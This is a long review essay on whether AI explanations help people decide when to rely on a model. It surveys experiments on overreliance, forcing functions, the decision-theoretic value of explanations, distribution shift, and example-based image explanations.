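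Fok and Weld's argument fits both sets of results, but the benefit on easy biographies is harder to explain by effort alone. Someone who can see at once that a person is a teacher has little to gain from studying highlights, and Zhang and colleagues had expected no effect on easy decisions. Perhaps the highlights helped people notice the classifier's bad reasons, which they could recognize because they already knew the answer. If so, such explanations could help people who supervise many easy decisions, such as clear-cut cases in content moderation.

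### Whether people read explanations at all

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) found that participants did not read every explanation, although the researchers had assumed they would. Participants predicted whether a university student would graduate or drop out, using a table of grades, credits and personal details. They answered first, then saw an AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students. Some of the 283 people in the analysis saw no explanation, while others saw which details had most influenced the AI's suggestion, shown as coloured highlights, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

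In the later part of the study, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. This figure probably overstates how often people ignore explanations. The instruction appeared with the easiest student in the set, and everyone who saw it had already given the answer that the AI then suggested, so they had little reason to read on.

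The timing data also fit the effort account. In 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation. They spent only about half as long on their final answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed, which makes sense because an explanation is more likely to change the answer when there is a disagreement to resolve. But it also means that people will rarely use an explanation to catch their own errors.

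Skipping the explanations did not seem to hurt accuracy. Participants were right on 75% of the final answers they gave in under two seconds and on 67% of those that took more than twenty seconds, though the slower decisions were probably harder. Overall, accuracy rose from 65.5% on first answers to 72.3% on final answers, just below the AI's 73%.

When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Text explanations made the odds of switching about 6.5 times as high as with no explanation (95% confidence interval 2 to 22), and bar charts had a similar effect. Highlights conveyed the same information but had no significant effect.

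People who had no experience with AI and saw text explanations switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. They could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones, as we would expect if the text made the AI seem competent without helping anyone check its answer. Among people with AI experience, the figures were 51% and 37%. Spillner and colleagues looked for these patterns after collecting the data and did not test the subgroup differences in right and wrong cases, so a new experiment would have to confirm them. Still, the patterns suggest that a signal effect can occur in other settings, even though the maze studies found none.

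### Making people think first

Designers can also make it harder for people to agree with the AI without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which are interface features that push people to think about a case before they follow the AI. For example, people may have to give their own answer before they see the AI's, or wait for an explanation to appear.

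The forcing functions reduced overreliance significantly more than showing people explanations did. But according to Vasconcelos and colleagues, they also led people to accept fewer right answers. Both effects could occur if people became less willing to accept any output, without getting better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. A highlighted path through a maze can help people tell them apart, because the path looks different when the AI is wrong.

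People also tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for a company whose customers can choose another product. Fok and Weld add that forcing functions slow decisions and require more mental effort.

Forcing functions most benefited people with a high need for cognition, which is a tendency to enjoy effortful thinking. They may therefore be least useful to the people who are least inclined to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected this trait to matter on hard mazes too, but found no evidence that it changed the effect of the explanations.

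Committing to an answer can also make people reluctant to abandon it. In Spillner and colleagues' study, the longer participants had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to switch when the AI disagreed. This reluctance protects them when the AI is wrong but leads to underreliance when the AI is right. The link may not be causal, since participants may have spent longer on some kinds of cases than on others.

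Spillner and colleagues suggest letting people choose whether to see an explanation, which would save time for those who don't want one. But if people asked for explanations only when they disagreed with the AI, they would still miss errors when they and the AI made the same mistake.

Designers could make errors easier to spot instead of making agreement harder. In the Stanford HAI article *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few kinds of explanation that take much less work to check than doing the task itself, and suggests, "Maybe we need to build some."

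Higher rewards also reduced overreliance in the maze studies, so people might check more carefully when an error could harm a patient. But professionals often have less time than crowd workers. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) in which clinicians had no time to study feature attributions for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had passed clinical validation. That evidence would help them judge how often the tool errs, but they would still have to find out which patients were affected.

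## Knowledge the person has and the model lacks

How much an explanation can help depends on what people already know and how well they use it. For example, a highlighted phrase in a beer review is quick to check, but it doesn't help someone who has already read the whole review and given the phrase its due weight. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, used decision theory to develop a way to calculate how much an explanation can help.

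### Why an ideal reasoner needs no explanation

Let *x* be the input, *ŷ* the model's output, *z* the explanation and *s* the right answer, which nobody knows when the decision has to be made. Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal reasoner who sees *x* and *ŷ* and knows exactly how often each kind of input goes with each answer. By Bayes' rule, the reasoner's belief about the answer after also seeing the explanation is

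*p*(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = *p*(*s* | *x*, *ŷ*) · *p*(*z* | *x*, *ŷ*, *s*) / *p*(*z* | *x*, *ŷ*)

Methods such as saliency maps compute the explanation from the input and the output. Once these two are fixed, so is the explanation, and its probability is one whether the review is really positive or negative. Seeing the explanation therefore changes neither the belief about the review nor the best decision. This also holds for LIME, which samples at random, because the sampling doesn't depend on whether the review is really positive.

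Let *R*(*v*) be the average score of an ideal reasoner who sees only the information *v* and always makes the best decision it allows. Then

*R*(*x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = *R*(*x*, *ŷ*)

Guo and colleagues prove this with David Blackwell's 1953 theorem on comparing sources of information. If the reasoner has all of the model's inputs, even the model's output adds nothing, so *R*(*x*, *ŷ*) = *R*(*x*).

If an explanation helps someone who can see the whole input, that person was not making full use of the input. Some people take in only a rough version of it, as a reader does when skimming. Highlights may give them the information with less effort than careful reading. Others have sound beliefs but choose erratically, perhaps for lack of time. An explanation can help them estimate whether the model is right. For example, they can compare the highlighted words with the words they would have relied on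 themselves.

Someone who knows nothing about how the inputs or the model's outputs relate to the right answer has no basis for such a comparison. An explanation could help this person only if it directly includes that information, such as the probability that the output is correct.

The proof doesn't cover explanations that include outside information. In Fok and Weld's example of Einstein's birthplace, the highlighted sentence came from a trusted source, and a reader who had only the question could learn something from it.

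### Three ways to value an explanation

Guo and colleagues define *a* as the decisions people make without the explanation, and *R*(∅) as the score of an ideal reasoner who sees nothing about the individual case and always gives the same answer.

| Quantity | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | *R*(*x*) − *R*(∅) | The most anyone could gain by using the input |
| Human-complementary value | *R*(*x*) − *R*(*a*) | The part of that gain missing from people's own decisions |
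| Behavioural value | People's average score with the explanation, minus their score without it | What people actually gain |

*R*(*a*) is the score an ideal reasoner would get if it saw only the person's decision and not the case. This can be higher than the person's own score. If someone gave the wrong answer every time, for example, the reasoner could reverse each answer.

The theoretic value depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation. To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues calculate *R*(*z*) − *R*(∅), the value of seeing only the explanation, and *R*(*a*, *z*) − *R*(*a*), the value the explanation alone adds to people's decisions.

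An invented example has 100 beer reviews, half of them positive. Each review's opening either praises the beer or doesn't, and its last line is either good or bad.

| Opening | Last line | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | Good | 38 | 2 |
| Praise | Bad | 2 | 8 |
| No praise | Good | 8 | 2 |
| No praise | Bad | 2 | 38 |

Always giving the same answer scores 50%. An ideal reasoner goes by the last line and scores 92%, so the theoretic value is 0.42.

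A hurried reader who relies on the opening scores 80%, so the human-complementary value for this reader is 0.92 − 0.80 = 0.12. Highlighting the praise in the opening adds nothing, because the reader has already used it. Suppose an explanation also highlights the last line, and this gets the reader to rely on that line in half of the twenty reviews where it disagrees with the opening. The reader's expected score rises to 86%, so the explanation's behavioural value is 0.06.

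A careful reader who already relies on the last line scores 92% alone and has a human-complementary value of zero, so the same highlights can only waste this reader's time or mislead them.

### Fake reviews and real ones

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews and to the beer and book reviews from Bansal and colleagues. The table shows each explanation's behavioural value as a change in accuracy, in percentage points.

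| Task | Explanation | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heatmap | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Fake hotel reviews | Random heatmap | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews | Single-sided highlights | +1 | 0 to 2 |
| Book reviews | Two-sided highlights | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Beer reviews | Single-sided highlights | −1 | −2 to 0 |
| Beer reviews | Two-sided highlights | −2 | −3 to −1 |

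Adaptive and hand-picked highlights also changed accuracy on the beer and book reviews by no more than about one point.

People judging hotel reviews used little of the information in the text. Their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretic value, which left much room for help. On the beer and book reviews, people's decisions already contained nearly everything the highlights could convey. The only exception was single-sided highlights on the book reviews, and people had also caught slightly more of the classifier's errors with these. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the poor results on these two tasks if applied beforehand.

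The gains on hotel reviews support the theory less than they appear to. Even the random heatmap raised accuracy by 7 points, and the intervals for real and random heatmaps overlap. Much of the gain may have come from people deferring to the model more often rather than using the text better, and the behavioural value does not separate the two.

Estimating how well an ideal reader could do is also difficult. If every review is unique, a reasoner who has seen each one with its answer will look perfect. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar reviews and check the reasoner's score on reviews held back from the estimate. Their figures still imply that an ideal reader would make hardly any mistakes on the hotel reviews, assuming half were fake. They say the comparison is strictly valid only if participants see the grouped versions, but participants in these older experiments read the original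 reviews.

They advise first testing a sample of people without explanations. If those people already use most of the available information, researchers can choose another task or look for explanations that add something.

### Cases unlike the training data

People might have more to contribute when a model meets cases unlike those it learned from. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argued that most experiments show AI at its best, because researchers draw the test cases from the same data as the training cases. They built a distribution shift into three tasks:

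- **Pretrial release:** People predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release by missing court or being arrested again. The data covered 40,551 defendants, with seven facts about each, such as age, race and prior arrests.
- **Reoffending:** People predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, from similar facts about 7,214 defendants.
- **Professions:** People read a short biography and chose among the five professions that Zhang and colleagues later used in their experiment. The data contained 205,360 biographies.

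To predict pretrial release outcomes, the researchers trained a linear classifier only on defendants aged 25 or over, so younger defendants were unfamiliar to it. For reoffending, the cutoff was 26. To predict professions, they trained the classifier on biographies of at least 281 characters and treated shorter ones as unfamiliar. They chose the cutoffs, and the sample of 180 familiar and 180 unfamiliar cases, to make the classifier's accuracy drop as much as possible. The size of the drop is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in practice.

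Each task had 1,296 crowd workers in six groups, and each person judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group had no help from the AI. The other groups first studied five or six examples with explanations. Some then judged the test cases alone, while others saw the classifier's predictions and explanations.

The group without any help shows what the shift did before explanations came into it:

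| Task | Cases | People alone | Classifier alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | Familiar | 60.9% | 68.4% | −7.5 |
| Pretrial release | Unfamiliar | 55.9% | 55.0% | +0.9 |
| Reoffending | Familiar | 60.0% | 65.5% | −5.5 |
| Reoffending | Unfamiliar | 54.5% | 56.1% | −1.6 |
| Professions | Familiar | 63.5% | 84.1% | −20.6 |
| Professions | Unfamiliar | 68.4% | 76.6% | −8.2 |

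No group in any task was significantly more accurate than the classifier. On familiar cases, every group was significantly less accurate. The classifier's lead was smaller on unfamiliar cases for nearly all groups, and a few groups did slightly better than the classifier on unfamiliar defendants. On unfamiliar biographies, every group still did significantly worse.

The classifier's lead over people working without help also shrank, so the effect does not require explanations. In the two tasks about defendants, people were less accurate on the unfamiliar cases, but the classifier's accuracy fell further.

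The experiment cannot show what explanations added, because no group saw the predictions without them. In the two tasks about defendants, accuracy did not differ significantly among the six groups on either familiar or unfamiliar cases, so predictions and explanations together brought no detectable gain. In the task about professions, the groups that saw predictions and explanations during the test were more accurate than most of the groups that didn't, but this could be because they copied the classifier more often.

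### Agreement with wrong predictions

For pretrial release, all six groups agreed with wrong predictions less often when the defendant was young. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people may be better at recognizing the AI's mistakes on unfamiliar cases. However, three of the six groups could not see the predictions during the test, so they "agreed" with a wrong prediction only when they made the same mistake on their own. The drop in these groups shows that people and the classifier made different mistakes about young defendants, which gives people an opportunity to catch errors but doesn't show that they caught any.

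Seeing the predictions reduced this advantage. People who saw predictions and explanations during the test generally agreed with more wrong predictions about young defendants than people who judged those defendants without seeing either. The results for the reoffending task were similar but less consistent.

The pattern reversed with biographies. People agreed with the classifier slightly more often on the short, unfamiliar biographies, even though it was less accurate on them. Most groups agreed with wrong predictions about equally often on both kinds of biography, but they accepted more of the right ones when the biography was short, which is why the classifier's lead shrank.

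Liu and colleagues suggest that people felt confident when they had a long text to read, and turned to the AI when the text was too short to settle the question. Yet people without help were right more often on short biographies than on long ones. They may have felt less confident about the short ones without being less accurate, but the experiment did not measure their confidence in each answer.

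### Letting people question the model

Liu and colleagues also tested interactive explanations. In the tasks about defendants, participants could change the defendant's age or number of prior arrests and see whether the prediction changed. In the task about biographies, they could delete words and choose how many of the most important words to highlight. Other participants saw ordinary highlights.

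People with interactive explanations were no more accurate than people with ordinary highlights, and they accepted wrong predictions about as often. Their median session also lasted 12 minutes, compared with 7 in the other groups. But in both tasks about defendants, more of them found the AI's help useful.

In a survey afterwards, participants named the three facts that had most influenced their predictions. For pretrial release, people who had used the interactive tools mentioned age and type of offence more often, and prior convictions less often, than people who had seen only highlights. For reoffending, they mentioned race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues worry that the tools may reinforce people's biases, though they call this finding preliminary. Race was, however, among the three facts most strongly correlated with reoffending in that dataset.

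### Knowing the subject

In these tasks, people saw the same facts about each defendant as the classifier did. Any advantage had to come from what they knew about the world. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied how people use such knowledge. They asked 26 people to think aloud while predicting incomes from personal data and professions from biographies, with an AI's predictions and explanations. The participants overruled the AI in three ways:

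- **Intuition about the answer:** They felt sure of a different answer.
- **Intuition about the features:** They saw that the AI had relied on something that shouldn't count, or had counted it in the wrong direction.
- **Intuition about the AI's limits:** They thought the case was of a kind that an AI would handle badly.

Only the second way depends on an explanation of the features the AI used. The doctor in the LIME paper was supposed to catch a bad flu prediction this way. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, a 2022 theoretical paper that Chen and colleagues build on, points out that highlights show only how the model decides, so people have to know for themselves how the decision should be made.

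People's knowledge can also be wrong. In Liu and colleagues' pilot study for the pretrial task, one participant saw that a violent offence counted towards the prediction that the defendant would keep to the terms of release, and thought it should count against that prediction. The pattern came from the data. Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing serious charges may behave more carefully because they have more to lose. A participant who rejects predictions because such a pattern seems wrong will reject some that are right.

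In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people who saw highlighted features did no better than they had alone, and relied too much on wrong predictions. They did better when the AI showed them similar cases instead. These results are exploratory because the experiment had only 26 participants, most of them experienced with machine learning. Thinking aloud may also have affected the results, as it may have in Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment.

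Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested explanations on a familiar subject and an unfamiliar one. In one experiment, 782 people predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and in the other, 561 people predicted whether an area of forest was mainly spruce or fir. In a pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about the first subject. Each participant judged 32 cases, first alone and then again after seeing a model's prediction. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw one of four explanations: the features that mattered most to the model overall, the features that mattered in that particular case, similar cases, or a change that would have flipped the prediction.

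Wang and Yin tested whether explanations helped people understand the model, recognize when it was uncertain, and trust it when it was right but not when it was wrong. The effects differed greatly between the reoffending task and the forest task, where many of the explanations achieved none of these aims. This fits the theory's prediction that someone with no relevant knowledge cannot judge an explanation. But the tasks differ in more than familiarity, and knowing more about reoffending than about forests doesn't make someone good at predicting it. Liu and colleagues' participants were right about only 60% of familiar defendants.

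People can also know enough that they don't need an explanation. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), 30 people built a house in the video game Minecraft while an AI helper collected materials. Each person worked with the helper three times, once without explanations, once with a short phrase describing what it was doing, and once with a diagram of the rules it followed.

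The 13 slower players finished sooner with the short phrases than without explanations, but the diagram did not speed them up. The 17 faster players took longer when they had explanations. Paleja and colleagues think the faster players could already anticipate the helper's behaviour, so reading about it distracted them. Players overall still rated the helper as more intelligent when they saw the diagram.

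The faster players, like the careful reader of beer reviews, may have had nothing left to gain from explanations. But Paleja and colleagues split the players into two groups only after seeing how fast each had built a house alone, and both groups were small. Building a house with a helper also differs from judging a prediction.

### Facts that only the person has

A doctor may notice that a patient looks ill, although nothing in the patient's record says so. Guo and colleagues treat such private information as part of the full input, but not the part the model receives. Researchers may not know whether people have any, so Guo and colleagues propose a test. If an ideal reasoner could do better with the record and the doctor's decision than with the record alone, the doctor must have used something the record lacks. In symbols, with *m* for the model's input, the test is whether

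*R*(*m*, *a*) > *R*(*m*)

An explanation could help the doctor combine the two kinds of information. Suppose that, before any evidence, a patient is as likely as not to have a disease. A blood test result triples the odds of disease, and a fever independently triples them too. The model reports a 75% chance of disease, or odds of 3 to 1, and the doctor can see that the patient has a fever.

If the model used only the blood test, the doctor should multiply the odds by three again, which gives 9 to 1, or 90%. If the model used only the fever, what the doctor learned from the patient adds nothing new, and the right figure is still 75%. A doctor who sees only the model's output can't tell which it used, but an explanation naming the fever or the blood test would settle it. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which assumes that the reasoner already has the model's input.

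Guo and colleagues reject Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation must let people verify the answer, partly because people may have private information. A note that a model is often wrong about patients under 25 doesn't let a doctor verify the model's answer for any particular patient, but it could prompt her to rely more on what she can see for herself. The objection is sound in theory, but Guo and colleagues have no experiment in which people with private information made better decisions because of such a note.

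A demonstration with chest X-rays estimated how much several kinds of explanation could add to decisions about whether to do a biopsy. The explanations by themselves added little, and the decisions contained information that the explanations lacked. However, the decisions came from a set of rules applied to written radiology reports, not directly from doctors, so the result does not show how doctors would respond to the explanations.

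Evidence from real workplaces is suggestive at best. Chen and colleagues cite a child welfare study by Cheng and Chouldechova, in which less experienced caseworkers followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely, while senior caseworkers did more screening of their own. The senior caseworkers may have known what else to look for. The finding shows how much caseworkers relied on the scores, but not whether an explanation would have improved their decisions.

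### When explanations should help

The theory and the experiments suggest several conditions that make a benefit more likely. Few experiments have varied them directly.

| Condition | Evidence from people's decisions |
|---|---|
| People are not already using the information in the case | Indirect. Guo and colleagues compared different tasks, and Paleja and colleagues compared faster and slower players, both after the fact |
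| The content of the explanation leads people to that information | Direct. Lai and Tan compared real and random heatmaps and found similar gains |
| People know enough to judge what the explanation shows | Partial. Wang and Yin varied the explanations within each subject, but not how much people knew about it |
| People are right where the model is wrong | Partial. Liu and colleagues varied how familiar the cases were to the model, but had no prediction-only baseline |
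| The person has facts that the model lacks | Not tested directly in any of these experiments |

Researchers could test the last condition by withholding one useful fact from a model and showing it to a random half of the participants. Within each half, some people would see only the model's predictions and others would also see explanations. If explanations help people use information the model lacks, they should improve decisions more in the half that has the fact. Researchers could then repeat the test on unfamiliar cases to see whether explanations still help when the model is wrong more often.

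## Explanations by comparison with examples

Someone who has never seen a Caspian tern cannot judge whether a classifier has correctly labeled a seabird as one. A heatmap over the bird's head does not help, because the person still doesn't know what a Caspian tern's head looks like. Photographs of Caspian terns supply some of that knowledge, and the person can compare them with the bird to judge the label directly. Guo and colleagues' ideal reasoner already knows how every species looks, so it would learn nothing from the photographs, but most people know far less.

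### How the displays work

The system needs a set of labelled photographs, usually the classifier's training set. A neural network converts each photograph into a list of numbers, called features, and the system treats photographs with similar lists as neighbours. When the classifier labels a new photograph, the system retrieves that photograph's closest neighbours, often only from the predicted class. The person compares them with the new photograph and accepts or rejects the label.

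A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) classifier finds the training photographs closest to the new one, for example the closest twenty, and chooses the most common label among them. These neighbours determine its answer, whereas neighbours retrieved after a different kind of classifier has answered may have played no part in it. A correspondence display also draws boxes around matching parts of the photographs, so that the person can compare one bird's beak with another's.

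Resemblance to the predicted class is weak evidence when another class looks much the same. Suppose that 90% of Caspian terns and 80% of elegant terns would match the retrieved photographs of Caspian terns as well as the bird in question does. If both species were equally likely to begin with, the match raises the chance of a Caspian tern only from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. To tell them apart more reliably, the person has to know how the two species differ, which photographs of only one species cannot show.

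### Similar photographs against heatmaps

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared neighbours with heatmaps on two tasks. In both, each crowd worker saw thirty photographs labelled by ResNet-34, an image classifier, and decided whether each label was right. One task had 161 workers and used photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 mostly everyday categories. The other had 159 workers and used photographs of dogs from 120 breeds.

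The researchers drew the photographs from three equal pools. The classifier had labelled the first pool correctly and the second wrongly. The third consisted of adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to make the classifier fail. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence, and each group except the baseline also saw one kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dogs |
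|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most striking object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest photographs from the predicted class | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, participants who saw neighbours did significantly better than those who saw Grad-CAM or a heatmap of the most striking object, which a separate network drew without reference to the classifier. Their gain over the baseline was between about zero and seven points, according to a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations. The baseline was demanding because all participants saw a short definition of the predicted class and three typical photographs of it before every question. The gain therefore comes from seeing similar examples in addition to typical ones.

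In one case, the classifier had labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet". The neighbours showed the lorikeet's blue and orange pattern, which the bird in the photograph lacked. Heatmaps often highlighted the main object whether the label was right or wrong. How well a heatmap located the object was at most weakly correlated with how well people made decisions (never above 0.22).

Eleven machine-learning researchers also took the ImageNet test. The six who saw neighbours were right 77% of the time, compared with 68% for the five who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, but these groups are too small to be strong evidence of a difference.

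On dogs, people who saw neighbours were significantly less accurate than the baseline group. With the unaltered photographs, they accepted 80% of the right labels and 67% of the wrong ones, compared with 75% and 58% in the baseline group. Their ability to tell right labels from wrong ones, measured by *d′*, was only slightly lower (0.39, compared with 0.47), and most of the difference between the groups was a greater willingness to accept labels.

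Whether accepting labels more readily does harm depends on how often the classifier is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues recalculated the results for the mix of photographs in the full dog collection, where the classifier is correct and highly confident on about 71% of photographs. On those photographs, people shown neighbours accepted 97% of the labels, and the baseline group accepted 87%. Across the full mix, people shown neighbours would be right 82.9% of the time, more often than any other group and slightly more often than a rule that accepts every label with at least 50% confidence (81.1%).

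### Why similar examples can hide an error

The system explains a prediction by retrieving the photographs from the predicted class that look most like the input. When the classifier confuses two similar-looking classes, these photographs support the wrong answer. On the dog task, they often showed a breed almost identical to the true one.

Kenny and colleagues found a related effect with handwritten digits in 2021. *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) describes the experiments, in which people rated how correct a neural network's labels were. Some saw the closest training images and others saw no explanation. The examples made wrong labels seem more correct, although people still recognized them as wrong. They did not make right labels seem more correct. A badly written 4 labelled "9" may look like a more reasonable mistake beside some narrow, angular 9s. That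 can be a fair judgement, but it also makes the error less obvious.

Everyone in those experiments had read such digits since childhood, so Ford and Keane showed 96 English speakers both familiar digits and digits from Kannada, an Indian script. Each person rated 21 labels from each script, nine of them wrong, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Every label appeared with three neighbours. The researchers counted a rating of 1 or 2 as judging the label wrong and a rating of 4 or 5 as judging it right.

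| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels recognized as right | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels recognized as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average rating of wrong labels | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Average time on a wrong label | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |

An English reader knows that a 2 may have a loop at the bottom and still be a 2, while a closed loop at the top makes it an 8. Someone who can't read Kannada also sees how the new digit differs from its neighbours, but doesn't know which differences matter. People spent no longer on wrong labels in the unfamiliar script, so they may not have noticed that they were missing anything. They also rated the examples beside these labels fairly helpful, at 3.71 out of 5.

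Ford and Keane's results show that having examples is not enough to make up for unfamiliarity with the script. Ford and Keane also conclude that the examples did not help people find errors in the unfamiliar script, but their experiment cannot show this because everyone saw examples. Without them, people might have caught even fewer errors, or more.

*HIVE* (2021) found a similar problem with photographs. Its study of nearly 1,000 people tested four explanation methods, including Grad-CAM and two prototype methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoPNet learns typical image parts for each class and compares them with parts of the new photograph. The explanations led people to trust predictions even when the predictions were wrong, and were not distinct enough to help people tell right predictions from wrong ones.

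*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) argues that the study tested prototype methods unfairly. The study's researchers asked for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, and such ratings can vary greatly from person to person. They also sorted the prototypes by class and hid the values showing how strongly each one matched, although many such classifiers weigh prototypes of different classes against each other. If these objections are right, the study may underestimate what people could do with the full display, but its results would still be a reason for caution about displays that omit the competing evidence.

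### Marking the parts that match

In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) built two image classifiers that compare parts of photographs. A person comparing whole photographs of two birds may focus on a shared blue sky or pose. Both classifiers start with the 50 training photographs that a kNN classifier ranks as most similar to the new one. They divide each photograph into 49 patches and re-rank the 50 by how closely their five best-matching patches resemble patches in the new photograph. They then assign the most common label among the top 20.

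The person sees up to five of these photographs from the predicted class, with boxes around the matching patches. The classifier uses the photographs and the boxed patches to produce the label, rather than retrieving them afterwards. In one example, an ordinary kNN classifier mistook an ibex against a blue sky for a parachute, because many parachute photographs have such skies. CHM-Corr, one of the new classifiers, matched mostly the animal's features and labelled it correctly.

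The experiment had 709 crowd workers, about sixty in each of six groups for each task. One task used ImageNet with corrected labels, and the other used photographs of 200 bird species. Each person judged thirty labels, and the researchers sampled equal numbers of right and wrong ones. Four of the groups give the clearest picture of the bird task. Where the paper gives no breakdown, the table's rates for right and wrong labels are calculated from overall accuracy and acceptance.

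| What people saw on the bird task | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Accuracy | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 label, no explanation | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% | 1.05 |
| kNN label and neighbours | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% | 1.35 |
| CHM-Corr label and neighbours, without boxes | 92.7% | 38.8% | 65.7% | 1.17 |
| CHM-Corr label and neighbours, with boxes | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 1.17 |

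People who saw boxes were significantly more accurate than each of the other three groups. The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the boxes. The boxes led people to reject many more wrong labels, but also more right ones, and *d′* did not change. The pattern was the same for the second correspondence classifier, EMD-Corr, where boxes raised accuracy from 64.1% to 67.6% while *d′* went from 1.09 to 1.04.

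The boxes seem to have made people more suspicious without making them better at telling right labels from wrong ones. The extra suspicion helped in this test because half the labels were wrong, and people who saw plain neighbours accepted too many. The researchers suspect that people lost confidence when some boxes marked background or other uninformative patches. If so, such boxes must have appeared beside right labels almost as often as beside wrong ones, because otherwise *d′* would have risen.

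The kNN group has the highest *d′* in the table but the lowest accuracy, because it accepted almost everything. Its members accepted "western gull" for a California gull 21 times. However, the classifiers made different mistakes on different sets of photographs, so *d′* may reflect how obvious those mistakes were as well as how useful the display was.

On ImageNet, the group without explanations was right most often, 81.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for kNN neighbours, 77.2% for CHM-Corr and 78.9% for EMD-Corr. The boxes made no significant difference. Neighbours had helped on ImageNet in the 2021 experiment, but there all the groups judged the same classifier, whereas here those with neighbours judged classifiers that choose labels by similarity. The mistakes of such a classifier may be harder to see because it has found similar photographs to support them.

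Nguyen and colleagues also calculated the accuracy of letting each classifier decide the cases it was confident about and leaving the rest to people. In both tasks, the ordinary ResNet-50 paired with people who saw no explanation was the most accurate, at 88.6% on ImageNet and 87.5% on birds. Better explanations for the hard cases did not make up for differences between the classifiers and the people judging them.

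### Showing the rival classes

In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed which neighbours people see. Their probable-class nearest neighbours are the closest photographs from each of the several classes that the classifier considers most likely. If the label is "Caspian tern", the person also sees the closest elegant tern and can look for the difference.

The researchers first tested whether these photographs could help a machine. They trained a second network, the comparator, to judge whether two photographs show the same species, with a score from 0 to 1. The system multiplies the classifier's probability for each likely class by the comparator's score for that class's neighbour:

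new score = classifier's probability × comparator's score

For a photograph of a lazuli bunting, the classifier gave 57% to indigo bunting, 24% to blue grosbeak and 16% to lazuli bunting. The comparator's scores were 0.00, 0.36 and 0.98. Multiplying the two sets of scores gives 0, 0.09 and 0.16, which moves the right species from third place to first. Across the test photographs of 200 bird species, this method raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6%. The neighbours therefore contain information about the answer that the classifier had not used.

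Sixty people from the researchers' institution then judged labels from the improved system. Each saw thirty birds, about half of them wrongly labelled, with five photographs beside each bird. For 33 people, all five photographs showed the predicted species, while the other 27 saw one photograph of each of the five most likely species. The wrong labels were hard to spot because they had all passed the comparator's check.

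| | Five photographs of the predicted species | One photograph each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Judgement accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |
| *d′* | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| *c* | −1.05 | −0.43 |

People who saw rival species caught more than twice as many errors as those who didn't, but they also rejected about one in five correct labels, compared with one in eleven. Both groups leaned towards accepting labels, but the people who didn't see rival species leaned much more strongly.

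Part of the ten-point gain in accuracy came from a difference in the labels the two groups judged. By chance, 53% of the labels that the first group judged were wrong, compared with 50% for the second, and both groups were less accurate on wrong labels. With equal numbers of right and wrong labels, accuracy would have been 56.6% for the first group and 64.5% for the second, a gain of 7.9 points.

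Signal detection theory can divide up the rest. When half the labels are wrong,

accuracy = ½ · [Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*) + Φ(*d′*/2 + *c*)]

where Φ turns a *z* value back into a proportion. If the first group had kept its *d′* but adopted the second group's threshold, its accuracy would have risen from 56.6% to 60.4%. If it had kept its threshold but gained the second group's *d′*, it would have reached 59.4%. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes could happen, about 4.5 points come from greater readiness to reject and about 3.5 from better discrimination.

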